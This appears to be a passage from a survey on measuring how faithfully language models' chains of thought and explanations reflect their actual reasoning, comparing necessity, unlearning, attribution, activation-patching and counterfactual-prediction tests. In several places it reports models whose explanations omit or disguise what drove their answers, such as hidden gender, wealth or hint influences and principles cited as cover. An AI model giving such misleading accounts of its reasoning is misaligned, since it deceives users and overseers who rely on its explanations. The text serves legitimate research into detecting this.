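Most tests of necessity simply change the chain and look at the answer. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, introduced four versions:

- Early answering: cut the chain off after each sentence in turn, and ask for the answer at each point.
- Adding mistakes: put an error into one sentence, let the model continue its reasoning from there, and ask for the answer.
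- Paraphrasing: have another model reword the beginning of the chain, let the original model continue, and ask for the answer.
- Filler tokens: replace the whole chain with dots.

If the answer stays the same after early answering or an added mistake, the model probably didn't need the part the researchers removed or corrupted. One of their questions was about a population in which 30% own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The model correctly multiplied the two to get 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20%, it calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%. So it was using the chain. But a model that noticed the error and corrected it would also be using the chain, and this test would count it as ignoring the chain.

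The other two tests check for different failures. Lanham and colleagues used filler tokens to test whether the extra computing time explained the improvement in the model's answers, and paraphrasing to test whether the model had hidden information in its choice of words. A changed answer is therefore a bad sign in the paraphrasing test, which reverses the usual interpretation.

A yes-or-no verdict on each answer misses smaller effects. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, corrupted one step, deleted everything after it, and measured how far the model's lead for the correct answer fell:

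score = 100 × (lead with clean chain − lead with corrupted chain) / |lead with clean chain|

The lead is the gap between the correct answer's raw score and its closest rival's, adjusted for how widely the model's scores usually vary. On GSM8K, two of the three models tested scored above 96. The effect was largest when the corrupted step came 70% to 85% of the way through the chain, and was small for later steps.

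Gemma's average was −52.5 on a logic task where it got 99% right, which means that corrupting the chain made it more confident in the correct answer. The chain may have been distracting the model, or deleting the later steps may have helped. In either case the text affected the answer, though in a way readers wouldn't expect. Ye and colleagues instead take the result to mean that the answer didn't depend on the reasoning.

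### Prompts and chains that don't belong together

Every natural effect involves a prompt and a chain that didn't originally go together. In Paul and colleagues' experiment, the model could get a question about Vulcan followed by reasoning about Neptune. A careful reader would notice the mismatch and go back to the question. GPT-4's low indirect effect on the maths problems may therefore partly reflect its skill at spotting reasoning that belongs to another problem. To that extent, the low effect would be weak evidence of how GPT-4 normally uses its own reasoning.

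Adding a hint causes less trouble than changing the question. If the chain written with the hint doesn't mention it, the model might well have written the same chain for the original prompt. A researcher can check this by calculating the probability the model assigns to the chain after each prompt. If the chain is very improbable after one of them, the result mostly reflects how the model handles unusual input.

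### When either cause would have been enough

Sometimes the prompt and the reasoning are each enough to produce the answer. Suppose the probability of C is 0.10 with neither the hint nor the new reasoning, 0.88 with either one alone, and 0.90 with both. The natural direct and indirect effects are then both 0.78, almost as large as the total effect of 0.80, and the interaction is −0.76. But removing only the hint from the hinted run, or replacing only its reasoning, lowers the probability by just 0.02.

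A test that edits the chain would show this reasoning to be unnecessary, which is correct under the definition of causal faithfulness because changing the steps wouldn't change the answer. But that result doesn't show that the model can't use the reasoning or never does. Measuring the chain's effect with and without the hint distinguishes reasoning that serves as a backup from reasoning the model never uses, which a single edit can't do.

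### Text that matters for something other than its meaning

A model may use the extra computing time, a pattern in the wording, or just the letter at the end of its chain instead of the chain's meaning. Lanham and colleagues found little sign of the first two in their 175-billion-parameter model. Dots in place of a chain brought no gain in accuracy, and paraphrased chains did about as well as the originals. The New York University experiment shows that other models can benefit from dots. Researchers have to remove the stated answer to rule out copying. Lanham and colleagues paraphrased only the beginnings of chains because the model nearly always gave its answer in the last few steps.

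When a model reads its chain, its activations at each word also contain information from the prompt. Blocking attention to the prompt leaves this information in place, so the professor's opinion could reach the answer through these activations without appearing in the words. Wang and colleagues count this as information passing through the chain, but they edit the visible text to check whether the words themselves support the answer.

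*Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) treats the model's internal states as the mediator. The researchers replaced the activations at the chain's tokens and compared the damage with that from matched replacements elsewhere. In some cases the two did almost the same damage, even though the chain's text looked plausible. A low result is evidence that the text had little influence too, because the words can affect the answer only through these activations, but a high result doesn't show that the words themselves mattered.

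### True steps that nothing depends on

Suppose a model is asked for 5!, writes "I remember that this is 120" and answers 120. If it did recall the answer, the sentence accurately describes what happened. But deleting the sentence wouldn't change the answer, so it fails every test of necessity. If the model had memorized the answer but written out the multiplication, those steps would fail the same tests, and they would also give a false impression of how it got the answer.

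Lanham and colleagues accept that reasoning can come after the conclusion and still be faithful. They argue only that reasoning has fewer ways to be unfaithful when the answer depends on it. They also acknowledge that they couldn't check the text against the model's real reasoning, because they had no separate access to it. Deleting words can't distinguish the true remark about memory from the misleading multiplication, because the model answers 120 without either.

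## Mechanistic faithfulness, or whether the steps match the model's internals

Suppose someone asks a model which of several spoons will heat up fastest in a bowl of soup. The model has stored the fact that metal conducts heat well, and this fact leads it to choose the metal spoon on its first pass over the question. It then writes "Metal conducts heat well, so it must be the metal spoon" and gives that answer. Deleting this sentence would not change the answer, as with the true remark about remembering 5!, but the sentence correctly explains why the model chose the metal spoon.

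A step like this is mechanistically faithful because its content matches something the network computes, and that computation contributes to the answer. A match alone isn't enough, because the network might represent heat conduction just because the question mentions hot soup, and choose the metal spoon for some other reason.

Barez and colleagues define a faithful explanation as a correct causal abstraction of the model's computation, which the sentence about metal could satisfy. But they also require each step to be causally relevant, and they count a step as irrelevant if replacing it with its negation leaves the answer unchanged. One of their examples shows how these requirements can conflict. A model explaining why √144 = 12 still answers 12 after someone deletes the step "144 = 12 × 12". Barez and colleagues conclude that the step violates causal relevance, but they also suggest that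 the model may have memorized that 12 × 12 = 144. If so, the step correctly names the fact the model used, and deleting the step did not remove that fact from the weights.

### Making the model forget a step

To remove the fact as well as the words, researchers have to change the model. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, call this a test of parametric faithfulness, because a model's weights are also known as its parameters. They call tests that only edit the text contextual. Their method has four stages:

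1. The model writes a chain of thought, and a program splits it into sentences.
2. For each sentence separately, the researchers train a copy of the model to make that sentence less probable. They train only on content words such as nouns, verbs and numbers, because training on every word tended to destroy the model's ability to write out reasoning at all. They also change only the part of each layer that earlier research had identified as a store of facts.
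3. They check that the forgetting worked and did little other damage.
4. They ask the original model and the altered copy for an answer without any chain of thought, and see whether the two answers differ.

The measure of whether the forgetting worked is called efficacy. If *p* is the sentence's probability before the training (adjusted for its length) and *p*\* is its probability afterwards:

efficacy = (*p* − *p*\*) / *p*

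A fall from 0.50 to 0.30 gives an efficacy of 40%. Average efficacy ranged from 19% to 72% across models and datasets. The researchers did not aim for 100%, because a model that can't produce an ordinary English sentence is probably broken. To check for other damage, they asked each altered model 20 other questions from the same dataset, and on average 95% to over 99% of the answers stayed the same. Scores on a broad test of knowledge fell by at most 0.3 percentage points.

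A chain counts as faithful if forgetting any one of its steps changes the answer. Tutek and colleagues tested four small models on school science questions (ARC-Challenge and OpenbookQA), statements about sport, and commonsense questions (StrategyQA). These are the percentages of chains that passed:

| Model | ARC-Challenge | OpenbookQA | Sports | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 40 | 44 | 29 | 31 |
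| Llama 3.2 3B | 64 | 69 | 65 | 71 |
| Mistral 7B | 40 | 60 | 45 | 48 |
| Phi-3 mini | 39 | 46 | 54 | 22 |

Tutek and colleagues regard these rates as lower bounds because an unchanged answer doesn't always mean the chain was unfaithful. The training may have failed to remove the knowledge, or the model may have had another good way to reach the same answer.

The test may also pass some chains too easily, partly because making the model forget a step can change its answer through accidental damage. For Llama 3.2 on StrategyQA, forgetting a step changed about 3% of the answers to other questions. Chains on that dataset average 8.5 steps, so about 23% would pass by chance if these accidental changes were independent. The actual pass rate is 71%. For Phi-3, however, the same calculation gives 14%, which is not far below the actual 22%. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric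 Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead scores a chain by the proportion of its steps that change the answer when forgotten, so long chains no longer benefit from having more chances to pass.

Another problem is that some steps state the answer. If the model forgets "so it must be the metal spoon", it may well stop choosing the metal spoon, and the chain then passes even if the model never used the fact about heat.

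Tutek and colleagues offer further evidence that the test works. The more thoroughly training erased a model's steps, the more often its answers changed (a correlation of about 0.93). This correlation is weaker support than it looks, because stronger training also does more accidental damage. Better evidence is that the altered models often reasoned differently. When an altered model gave the same new answer with and without a chain, another language model judged 67% to 94% of the time that the new chain supported a different answer from the old one. People's ratings of how well a step supported the answer hardly correlated (0.15) with how much the answer's probability fell when the step was erased.

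### Knowledge behind the silent answer

The unlearning test measures which knowledge the model uses when it answers without a chain, because that is how the altered model is tested. This suits the spoon example very well, but it is less informative about a problem that the model can solve only by writing out its working. Tutek and colleagues therefore apply the test only when the model gives the same answer with and without a chain, because otherwise they can't be confident that it reasons the same way in both cases. Even matching answers don't guarantee this, because a model could reach the same answer by two different methods.

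The test also works better for facts than for methods. Tutek and colleagues chose questions in ordinary language partly because factual knowledge is easier to unlearn than arithmetic. It's also hard to say what a model should forget in order to unlearn a step such as "I'll rule out option A first".

Finally, the test can't detect what a chain leaves out because, as Sun and colleagues point out, it covers only knowledge that the chain puts into words. Zaman and Srivastava ran it on prompts with hints, including the professor's line, using chains that never mentioned the hint that had changed the answer. For the smaller Llama model, at least half of the chains they could test had a step that passed. In the professor example, the argument for C could therefore cite a chemistry fact that contributed to the model's silent choice of C, while omitting the professor's line that changed the answer.

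### Comparing what the answer and the explanation depend on

*On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) proposes CC-SHAP, a measure that doesn't alter the model. It compares how much each prompt token contributes to the answer with how much it contributes to the explanation.

The calculation uses Shapley values, which divide credit among several contributors. To find a token's Shapley value, researchers hide parts of the prompt and measure how much revealing that token changes the probability of the output. They average this change over all the orders in which they could reveal the tokens. The number of combinations doubles with each extra token, so in practice they use a random sample.

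Suppose a prompt has only three tokens that matter: "professor", "nitrogen" and "which". The model gives C a probability of 0.30 with all three hidden and 0.70 with all three visible. Revealing "professor" raises the probability by 0.46 if it is revealed first, 0.40 if second and 0.34 if last, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.40. If the values for "nitrogen" and "which" are 0.05 and −0.05, the three values add up to the total rise of 0.40.

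The next step is to divide each value by the sum of their absolute sizes, here 0.50, which gives the shares in the second column below. For the explanation, the researchers repeat the process for each token the model writes and average the shares. In this example the explanation has two tokens:

| Prompt token | Share for the answer | Share for first explanation token | Share for second explanation token | Average for the explanation |
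|---|---|---|---|---|
| professor | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| nitrogen | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| which | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

CC-SHAP is the cosine similarity of the answer's profile and the explanation's average profile. It is 1 when they have the same proportions and −1 when they are exact opposites:

CC-SHAP = (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8 − 0.1 × 0.1) / (√0.66 × √0.66) = 0.15 / 0.66 ≈ 0.23

The score is low because the answer depends mainly on the professor and the explanation mainly on nitrogen. An explanation with average shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 would score 0.95.

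Parcalabescu and Frank say this measures self-consistency, which they consider necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of 36 + 59 shows why it isn't sufficient. The method the model used and the school method it described both depend on the same two numbers, so the profiles might match closely even though the description was wrong.

Matching profiles may not be necessary for faithfulness either. Suppose a model truthfully writes "the professor's opinion made no difference to my answer". The model couldn't write this without reading the professor's line. The line therefore contributes to the explanation but not to the answer, so the profiles would differ even though the explanation is accurate.

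Parcalabescu and Frank applied CC-SHAP to 11 models. On three of their five tasks, the average scores for chains of thought ranged from −0.21 to 0.35. The highest score came from GPT-2, an old and weak model, on a task where its accuracy was no better than chance. A model can evidently score high without having any good reasons for its answers.

### Why decoding a step is not enough

CC-SHAP needs only the prompt and the output probabilities. Researchers who can see a model's activations can look for the content of a step directly, most simply by training a probe to detect it. But detecting "metal conducts heat" just after the model has written those words is almost no evidence of how the model chose its answer. A network turns any text it reads into activations, so the same probe would probably detect the sentence if a person had pasted it in. Li and colleagues encountered this problem in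 their security study.

Ye and colleagues probed Gemma's activations on a task that required keeping track of nested brackets. At the end of each written step, the probes identified the number of open brackets with 82% accuracy, but Gemma solved none of the problems when it wrote a full chain. Ye and colleagues conclude that the model had the right information but failed to use it. The probes' labels came from the written steps, so the probes may instead have detected what the model had just read. Under either interpretation, a probe may decode information that does not contribute to the model's answer.

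Comparing whole chains with activations requires similar caution. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) tracks how content develops across a model's layers and across its written text. The two develop more similarly in faithful chains, particularly towards the end. But by then the model has processed nearly the whole chain, so we should expect some similarity regardless of what produced the answer.

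Probing before the model writes the step gives better evidence. If a probe finds the fact about heat at the end of the question, the model can't have got it from its own chain. This still doesn't show that the fact affected the answer. To test that, researchers have to change the activations.

### Changing the activations

One method is activation patching, which copies activations between runs as interchange interventions do. Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers often first train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents the activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Many of these features correspond to recognizable concepts.

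Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2025), in *How does Chain of Thought Think?*, combined the two methods on school maths problems. They ran two models, with 70 million and 2.8 billion parameters, on each problem twice, once with three worked examples in the prompt and once with the problem alone. They then copied feature values from the run with examples into the run without, and measured the change in the log-probability of the correct answer. In one version of the test, copying two features in the larger model raised the log-probability by more than 3.2, making the correct answer about 25 times as probable. In the smaller model, copying features didn't reliably raise the log-probability and often lowered it. Chen and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought prompting makes reasoning more faithful, but only in sufficiently large models.

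The experiment doesn't support that conclusion, because it never compares the model's written steps with its internals. "Chain of thought" here means the worked examples in the prompt. Chen and colleagues patched only the last token of the input, at an early layer they chose because features there are easier to interpret. The result shows that worked examples put the larger model into a state that favours the correct answer. This could be because the model has started to reason, or because the examples show what an answer looks like.

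Oddly, randomly chosen features also often worked better in the larger model than those that differed most between the two runs. Chen and colleagues think the useful information is spread over many moderately active features. Another possible cause is that they trained a separate autoencoder for each kind of prompt. Features with the same number in the two autoencoders need not represent the same concept, so the swaps may not have transferred the intended concepts.

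Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, avoid this problem by using one autoencoder for both runs. They compare a model's activations when it answers directly with its activations when it answers after its own chain, find the features active in both, and remove these from the direct run. The score is the resulting fall in the answer's probability:

Δ*p* = P(answer) − P(answer with the shared features removed)

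Across five models and four datasets, removing the shared features usually lowered the probability substantially, while removing the same number of other active features barely changed it. The amount of overlap predicted the size of this effect poorly, as cases with above-median overlap had an above-median Δ*p* only 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The result also depended on the layer, and in one Llama model, Δ*p* could differ by 0.3 between neighbouring layers.

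This is good evidence that the direct answer depends on features that are also active after the chain, but not that any particular sentence in the chain is true. In an example about Chinese folk art, one shared feature was for exam-style text, which could easily affect an answer but isn't a reason for it. Wang and colleagues also found that some shared features with large effects never appeared in the written reasoning. Like the unlearning test, their method applies only where the model gives the same answer with and without a chain.

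The evidence would be more convincing if researchers changed the content of a step inside the model and got the specific new answer that change implies. Anthropic did this in its Dallas experiment by replacing Texas with California. For the spoon question, a researcher could try to make the network represent wood as the better conductor and see whether it chose the wooden spoon. A switch to "wood" would be hard to explain unless the model was using the fact about conduction, whereas a fall in the probability of "metal" could come from general damage.

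If the answer doesn't change, the step may still be faithful. Barez and colleagues describe evidence that when researchers block one route through a network, another can take over. They add that most methods examine one token at a time, whereas a reasoning step covers many. Circuit tracing can show in more detail how features lead to an answer, but *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) notes that it takes a lot of computation for long chains. The Dallas experiment avoided this problem because Claude answered without writing a chain.

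## Counterfactual faithfulness, or whether the text predicts other answers

When asked "Is it hard to get a BLT in Casablanca?", GPT-4 answered yes and explained that Morocco is mostly Muslim, that people there don't commonly eat pork, and that a BLT contains bacon. A reader would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is also hard to find in Casablanca, but it said the opposite.

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* uses this case to show that an explanation can be coherent and factually correct and still mislead people about the model. A reason usually applies to more than one question, so it implies how the model would answer other inputs. The explanation is counterfactually faithful if the model's actual answers to those inputs match the implied ones. In the professor example, the argument for C implies that the model would still choose C without the professor's line, but the model does not choose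 C when that line is removed.

Researchers can test counterfactual faithfulness without seeing inside the network. The explanation need not have influenced the answer, so the test also applies to explanations written after the answer. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar distinction between explanatory faithfulness, which researchers often test by changing the input, and causal faithfulness, which also requires the answer to depend on the explanation.

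### Inserted words

The earliest of these tests for free text checks only whether an explanation mentions something that changed the answer. *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) applied it to models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In one case the first sentence described a man in a black suit and the second was "A tall person in a suit." The model answered "neither", because not all men are tall. When "blue" was inserted before "suit", the model answered "contradiction", but its explanation was "A man is not a tall person." The explanation failed the test because it didn't mention "blue".

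To find such words, Atanasova and colleagues trained a second model to propose insertions. For one system, its insertions changed the answer on 56.7% of the test items. The explanation left out the insertion in 46.1% of those cases, or 26% of all items. When they added random adjectives and adverbs to the search, the highest rate on each dataset was between 37% and 59%. These rates depend on how hard someone searches for failures, so they don't estimate how often explanations are unfaithful in general. Atanasova and colleagues concede that an inserted word may shift the model's attention to another part of the input, which then decides the answer, but they think the explanation should still mention the word.

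A second test in the same paper comes closer to measuring commitment. The model had to pick which of two sentences violates common sense, and the researchers then replaced the sensible sentence with the model's own explanation. If the model's choices were consistent with its explanation, its answer should have stayed the same. The worst system changed its answer in 40% of cases.

Siegel and colleagues found two flaws in the inserted-word test. An explanation that copies out the whole input can never omit the inserted word, so it gets a perfect score. The test also counts a word as important only if it flips the answer, so a word that moves an answer's probability from 49% to 51% can count, while one that moves it from 1% to 49% doesn't.

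Their correlational test repairs both flaws. It measures the size of each shift by the total variation distance between the answer probabilities before (P) and after (Q) the insertion:

TVD = ½ × Σ |P(answer) − Q(answer)|

If the three answers had probabilities of 0.20, 0.70 and 0.10 before the insertion and 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60 after it, the distance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.4 + 0.5) = 0.5. The score is the correlation, over many insertions, between this distance and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word. To score well, a model has to mention the words that shifted its probabilities most and leave out those that had little effect.

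The two tests can rank the same explanations differently. Llama 2 70B omitted the decisive word in 24% of cases on commonsense questions and 29% on the sentence-pair task, so the commonsense explanations score better on the older test. But on the newer test, the correlation was only 0.08 for the commonsense questions, compared with 0.41 for the sentence pairs. The commonsense explanations tended to repeat large parts of the question, so they mentioned inserted words whether or not those words affected the answer.

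Both tests check only whether the explanation contains the inserted word. Siegel and colleagues acknowledge that an illogical explanation would pass if it contained the right words. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) still uses the older test, with a GPT model choosing insertions that make sense.

### The effects of concepts

A single adjective rarely decides a hard question, so Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, changed whole concepts, such as a person's age or gender. In their opening example, GPT-3.5 compared two applicants for a nursing job, a man of 54 and a woman of 26, and chose the woman in 74 of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it chose the older candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations often cited age, traits and skills, but never gender.

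Matton and colleagues define two quantities for each concept C in a question *x*. The causal effect is how far the model's answer probabilities move when C changes, averaged over its other plausible values *c*′:

CE(*x*, C) = average over *c*′ of KL( P(answer | *x* with C set to *c*′) ‖ P(answer | *x*) )

The explanation-implied effect (EE) is how often the model's explanations for the original question and its changed versions imply that C influenced the answer. Faithfulness on the question is the correlation between CE and EE across all the concepts in the question.

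To estimate these, GPT-4o lists the concepts in a question, rewrites the question with each one changed or removed, and judges which concepts are influential according to each explanation. The model under test answers every version 50 times. Because this is a small sample for estimating probabilities, a Bayesian hierarchical model also uses data from other questions, assuming that concepts of the same kind have effects of similar size throughout a dataset.

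In one question, a rich man and a low-income man were helping with a bake sale. The low-income man asked for help with measurements, and the rich man double-checked the oven. When asked which of them is "generally incompetent", both GPT models almost always answered that this was undetermined.

| Concept | GPT-3.5: CE | GPT-3.5: EE | GPT-4o: CE | GPT-4o: EE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
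| What they had signed up for | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Their wealth | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.00 |

GPT-4o's explanations cited the ambiguity of the men's actions. But when the researchers removed the information about wealth, it frequently chose the man who asked for help. So the mention of wealth contributed to its refusal to choose, probably because of safety training, and its explanations hid this. Its faithfulness score was −0.34. (The plain correlation of its two columns is about −0.5, so borrowing from other questions made a noticeable difference.)

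GPT-3.5 scored 0.72, although its explanations left out wealth almost as consistently. When the men's wealth was swapped, the model became more than twice as likely to call the man asking for help incompetent. Matton and colleagues point out that hiding a social bias may be worse than hiding a safety measure, so the higher score doesn't mean the explanations are safer to rely on. They therefore consider the pattern of omissions at least as important as the score.

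On 30 questions of this type, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. On 30 medical exam questions, they scored 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34 respectively. The ranking is uncertain, since the interval for GPT-3.5's 0.75 runs from 0.42 to 1.00. Individual cases are more informative. One question was about treating a young woman who had collapsed at cheerleading practice and was refusing food. Claude's answer depended most on her mental state on arrival (CE 0.32), which never appeared in its explanations, while her vital signs (CE 0.07) nearly always did.

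This method scores an explanation on whether it presents a concept as influential, not on whether it gets the direction of the influence right. An explanation that cites age as an advantage scores the same as one that cites it as a drawback, although the two imply opposite answers about an older candidate.

### Observers who predict the answer

To predict the model's answer, an observer has to consider which answer the explanation supports. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, language models generated roughly ten related questions for each explanation of a yes-or-no answer. People then judged which answer, if any, the explanation implied for each question. Precision is the share of implied answers that the model gave. A second measure, generality, is higher when the related questions are more varied, because a broad explanation such as "humans do not eat meat" implies answers to a wider range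 of questions than "Muslims do not eat pork".

GPT-4's chains of thought had a precision of 81%, and the explanations it wrote after answering had 84%. Guessing would give about 50%. Explaining before answering therefore brought no clear benefit. When the researchers forced models to explain the answer they had rejected, precision fell from 83% to 38%, which shows that the measure can detect bad explanations. People's ratings of plausibility hardly correlated with precision (0.01), although raters agreed moderately with one another (0.39).

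But 81% may make the explanations look better than they are, because the observer might have guessed many of the answers without them. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) argues that it is difficult to ensure that people use the explanation rather than their knowledge of the world. The test can also understate faithfulness. "Omnivores can use chopsticks" implies that pigs can, but a model that doesn't classify pigs as omnivores could answer no and still be consistent with its explanation.

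### Normalized simulatability gain

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, subtract what the observer could predict anyway, as Hase and colleagues had done for earlier rationales. Their observer, called the predictor, is also a language model. It sees a question, the answer that the model under test gave, and a second, similar question. It predicts the model's answer to the second question, once without the explanation of the first answer and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieves:

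NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose the predictor is right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them. The gain is 9 percentage points out of a possible 30, so the normalized simulatability gain (NSG) is 0.30. Perfect prediction with explanations would give 1, and explanations that make the predictor less accurate give a negative score.

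Mayne and colleagues wanted a measure that would stay useful as models improve. Tests that plant misleading cues work only when the cues mislead the model, which happens less often with newer models. The new measure requires only that the model's answers change when relevant facts change.

They took 1,000 pairs of questions from each of seven datasets. The questions in six of them call for a prediction about a person, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will soon leave, and the two people in a pair differ in at most two features. The seventh, Moral Machines, has dilemmas about self-driving cars. Eighteen models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, answered the questions and explained their answers. Five models served as predictors, and four of them were also among the eighteen.

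On average, explanations helped for every model. The NSG ranged from 11% for the smallest Qwen model to 37% for a small Gemma model, so at best they removed about a third of the errors. Larger Qwen models did better than smaller ones, but size made no clear difference among the commercial models. Results were weaker on Moral Machines, where the mean was only 6% and one Gemma model scored −30%.

These results are mostly about explanations the models wrote for users. For the Qwen models, Mayne and colleagues also tested the raw chains of thought, which still helped but consistently scored lower than the explanations. The chains were over five times as long, and nobody had asked the models to name the important factors in them, so the predictors may have had more trouble finding the relevant part.

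### Explanations that mislead every predictor

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading ("egregious" in an earlier version of the paper) if all five predictors get the second answer wrong after reading it. The rate of such explanations was 15% for the smallest Qwen model and 6% to 9% for the commercial models.

In one dilemma, a car could continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, with the explanation that the numbers were equal, so it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. With the genders reversed, the car should again continue under that principle, but GPT-5.2 chose to swerve and kill the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

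Gender may well have decided both answers, with the principle serving as a cover, but each model answered each question only once in the main experiment, so a single reversal could also be chance. Other results showed little sign that models hide their use of sensitive attributes. Changing a person's race, sex or age in income predictions made a highly misleading explanation no more likely, while changing radiation therapy in predictions of cancer recurrence made one 1.8 times as likely. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mostly have trouble putting the relevant factors into words.

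The definition requires the predictors to be wrong with the explanation, but some of them might also have been wrong without it, so the 6% to 15% shouldn't be read as the share of explanations that caused an error.

### Where the gain comes from

A bias in the predictors complicates the main result. When they saw two slightly different questions and no explanation, they often expected the answer to change when it didn't. The predictor gpt-oss-20b made this mistake in 35% of the cases where the answer stayed the same, and the rate fell to 18% when it also read the explanation. Mayne and colleagues interpret this drop as explanations correcting the predictors' errors.

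It could also mean that any confident argument for the first answer makes a predictor more likely to expect that answer again. The results don't rule this out. gpt-oss-20b improved by 17.2 points on unchanged answers but by only 10.9 points overall. So if more than about 63% of the answers stayed the same, the explanations must have made it worse at predicting the ones that changed. For the other four predictors, the thresholds range from 65% to 89%.

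*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, a later study, applied the same measure to the chains of thought of three small reasoning models and looked at changed answers separately. When the second question changed the model's answer, reading the chain lowered the predictors' accuracy by 2 to 3 points. Changed answers are the ones that show which features a model relies on, so this seriously weakens the positive case, at least for chains of thought from small models. It would help if researchers always reported the gain for changed and unchanged answers separately.

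*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) also uses the measure, on multiple-choice questions, and tells the predictor to forecast the other model's behaviour rather than answer the question itself. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports a related test with both human users and model judges, and Mayne and colleagues describe its findings as positive.

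### Which other questions count

All these scores depend on which related questions someone chose. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* accepts this and suggests that users and developers decide which questions they care about.

Mayne and colleagues argue that real records test explanations better than invented changes do. When they applied Matton and colleagues' method to cancer data, it changed a patient's age from her sixties to her thirties but still listed her as having reached menopause at or after 40. A model's answer about an impossible patient is weak evidence about whether its explanation is faithful. Real records also differ in several features at once, so they test whether an explanation captures how features combine.

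But real records can miss the influences that people worry about most. Hospital databases don't record what a Stanford professor thinks, so a model that always defers to professors could get an excellent score. The NSG also fell steadily as the second question differed from the first in more features. On questions about social stereotypes, with changes written by a language model, it was 9% for one model and 3% for another, while both averaged about 35% on the main datasets. A score therefore needs a description of the questions used to measure it, just as claims about a network's algorithm need a stated set of interventions.

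### Good predictions from a wrong account

An explanation can help an observer predict a model's answers without describing how the model reaches them. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it adds describes carrying the one, but the model uses a different method. An observer who believed the explanation would still correctly predict the model's answer to every sum it gets right.

Defenders can reply that most users want an explanation to help them predict what the model will do. Someone deciding whether to use a model for loan applications needs to know how it will treat the next applicant and has little interest in which layers produce the decision. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* makes the converse point that a model's raw weights describe it perfectly but don't help a human observer.

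The reply is fair as long as nobody cites the score as evidence about the model's internals. Better questions also narrow the gap. Two methods of addition may make different mistakes on very long sums, so an observer who believed the wrong account would mispredict some answers. But if two accounts lead to the same predictions on every input, no test of this kind can tell them apart.

### Inconsistent answers and weak predictors

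A model may explain an answer truthfully and then answer the next question on a different basis. In one dilemma with equal numbers of deaths, GPT-5.2 wrote that it had chosen "arbitrarily", which may have been accurate but doesn't help a predictor anticipate the model's other answers.

To measure how much of the shortfall comes from inconsistency in the model's answers, researchers can sample many answers to each question and calculate how well a predictor would do if it always guessed the most common one. For Qwen3-32B this ceiling was an NSG of 78%, and its explanations achieved 36%. For the largest Gemma model the figures were 91% and 35%. Inconsistency therefore explains less than half of the shortfall in both models.

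In other cases inconsistency matters more. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* trained models to write shorter chains, and the NSG fell significantly in 11 of 15 settings. The drop tracked the loss of consistency much more closely than the loss of length. Before training, Olmo3-7B predicted diabetes for every patient with diabetic glucose levels and almost nobody else, and its chains named glucose as the deciding factor. After training in one of the settings, it predicted diabetes for about half of the prediabetic patients and a quarter of those with normal levels, while its chains still presented prediabetic glucose as the main risk factor. Its NSG on this task fell from 77% to 12%.

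A chain that presents glucose as the main factor suggests a regularity that no longer exists, even if the chains are no less honest than before and the model has merely become erratic. Mayne and colleagues think a perfectly faithful model would state its uncertainty in the explanation, and say they never saw a model do so.

The score also depends on the predictor, which may be too weak to use a good explanation or strong enough to need it less. With explanations, Qwen3-32B's accuracy rose from 65% to 77%, an NSG of 34%. Gemini 3 Flash was more accurate throughout, but the same kind of explanations raised its accuracy only from 79% to 84%, an NSG of 23%. The five predictors largely agreed on which models explained themselves best (0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1), so comparisons between models are more reliable than the absolute scores.

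### Whether models know something about themselves

If any sensible explanation helped the predictor, the gain would show little about the model that wrote it. Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. These are the scores for the three best models in each family:

| Family | NSG with own explanation | NSG with another model's explanation |
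|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

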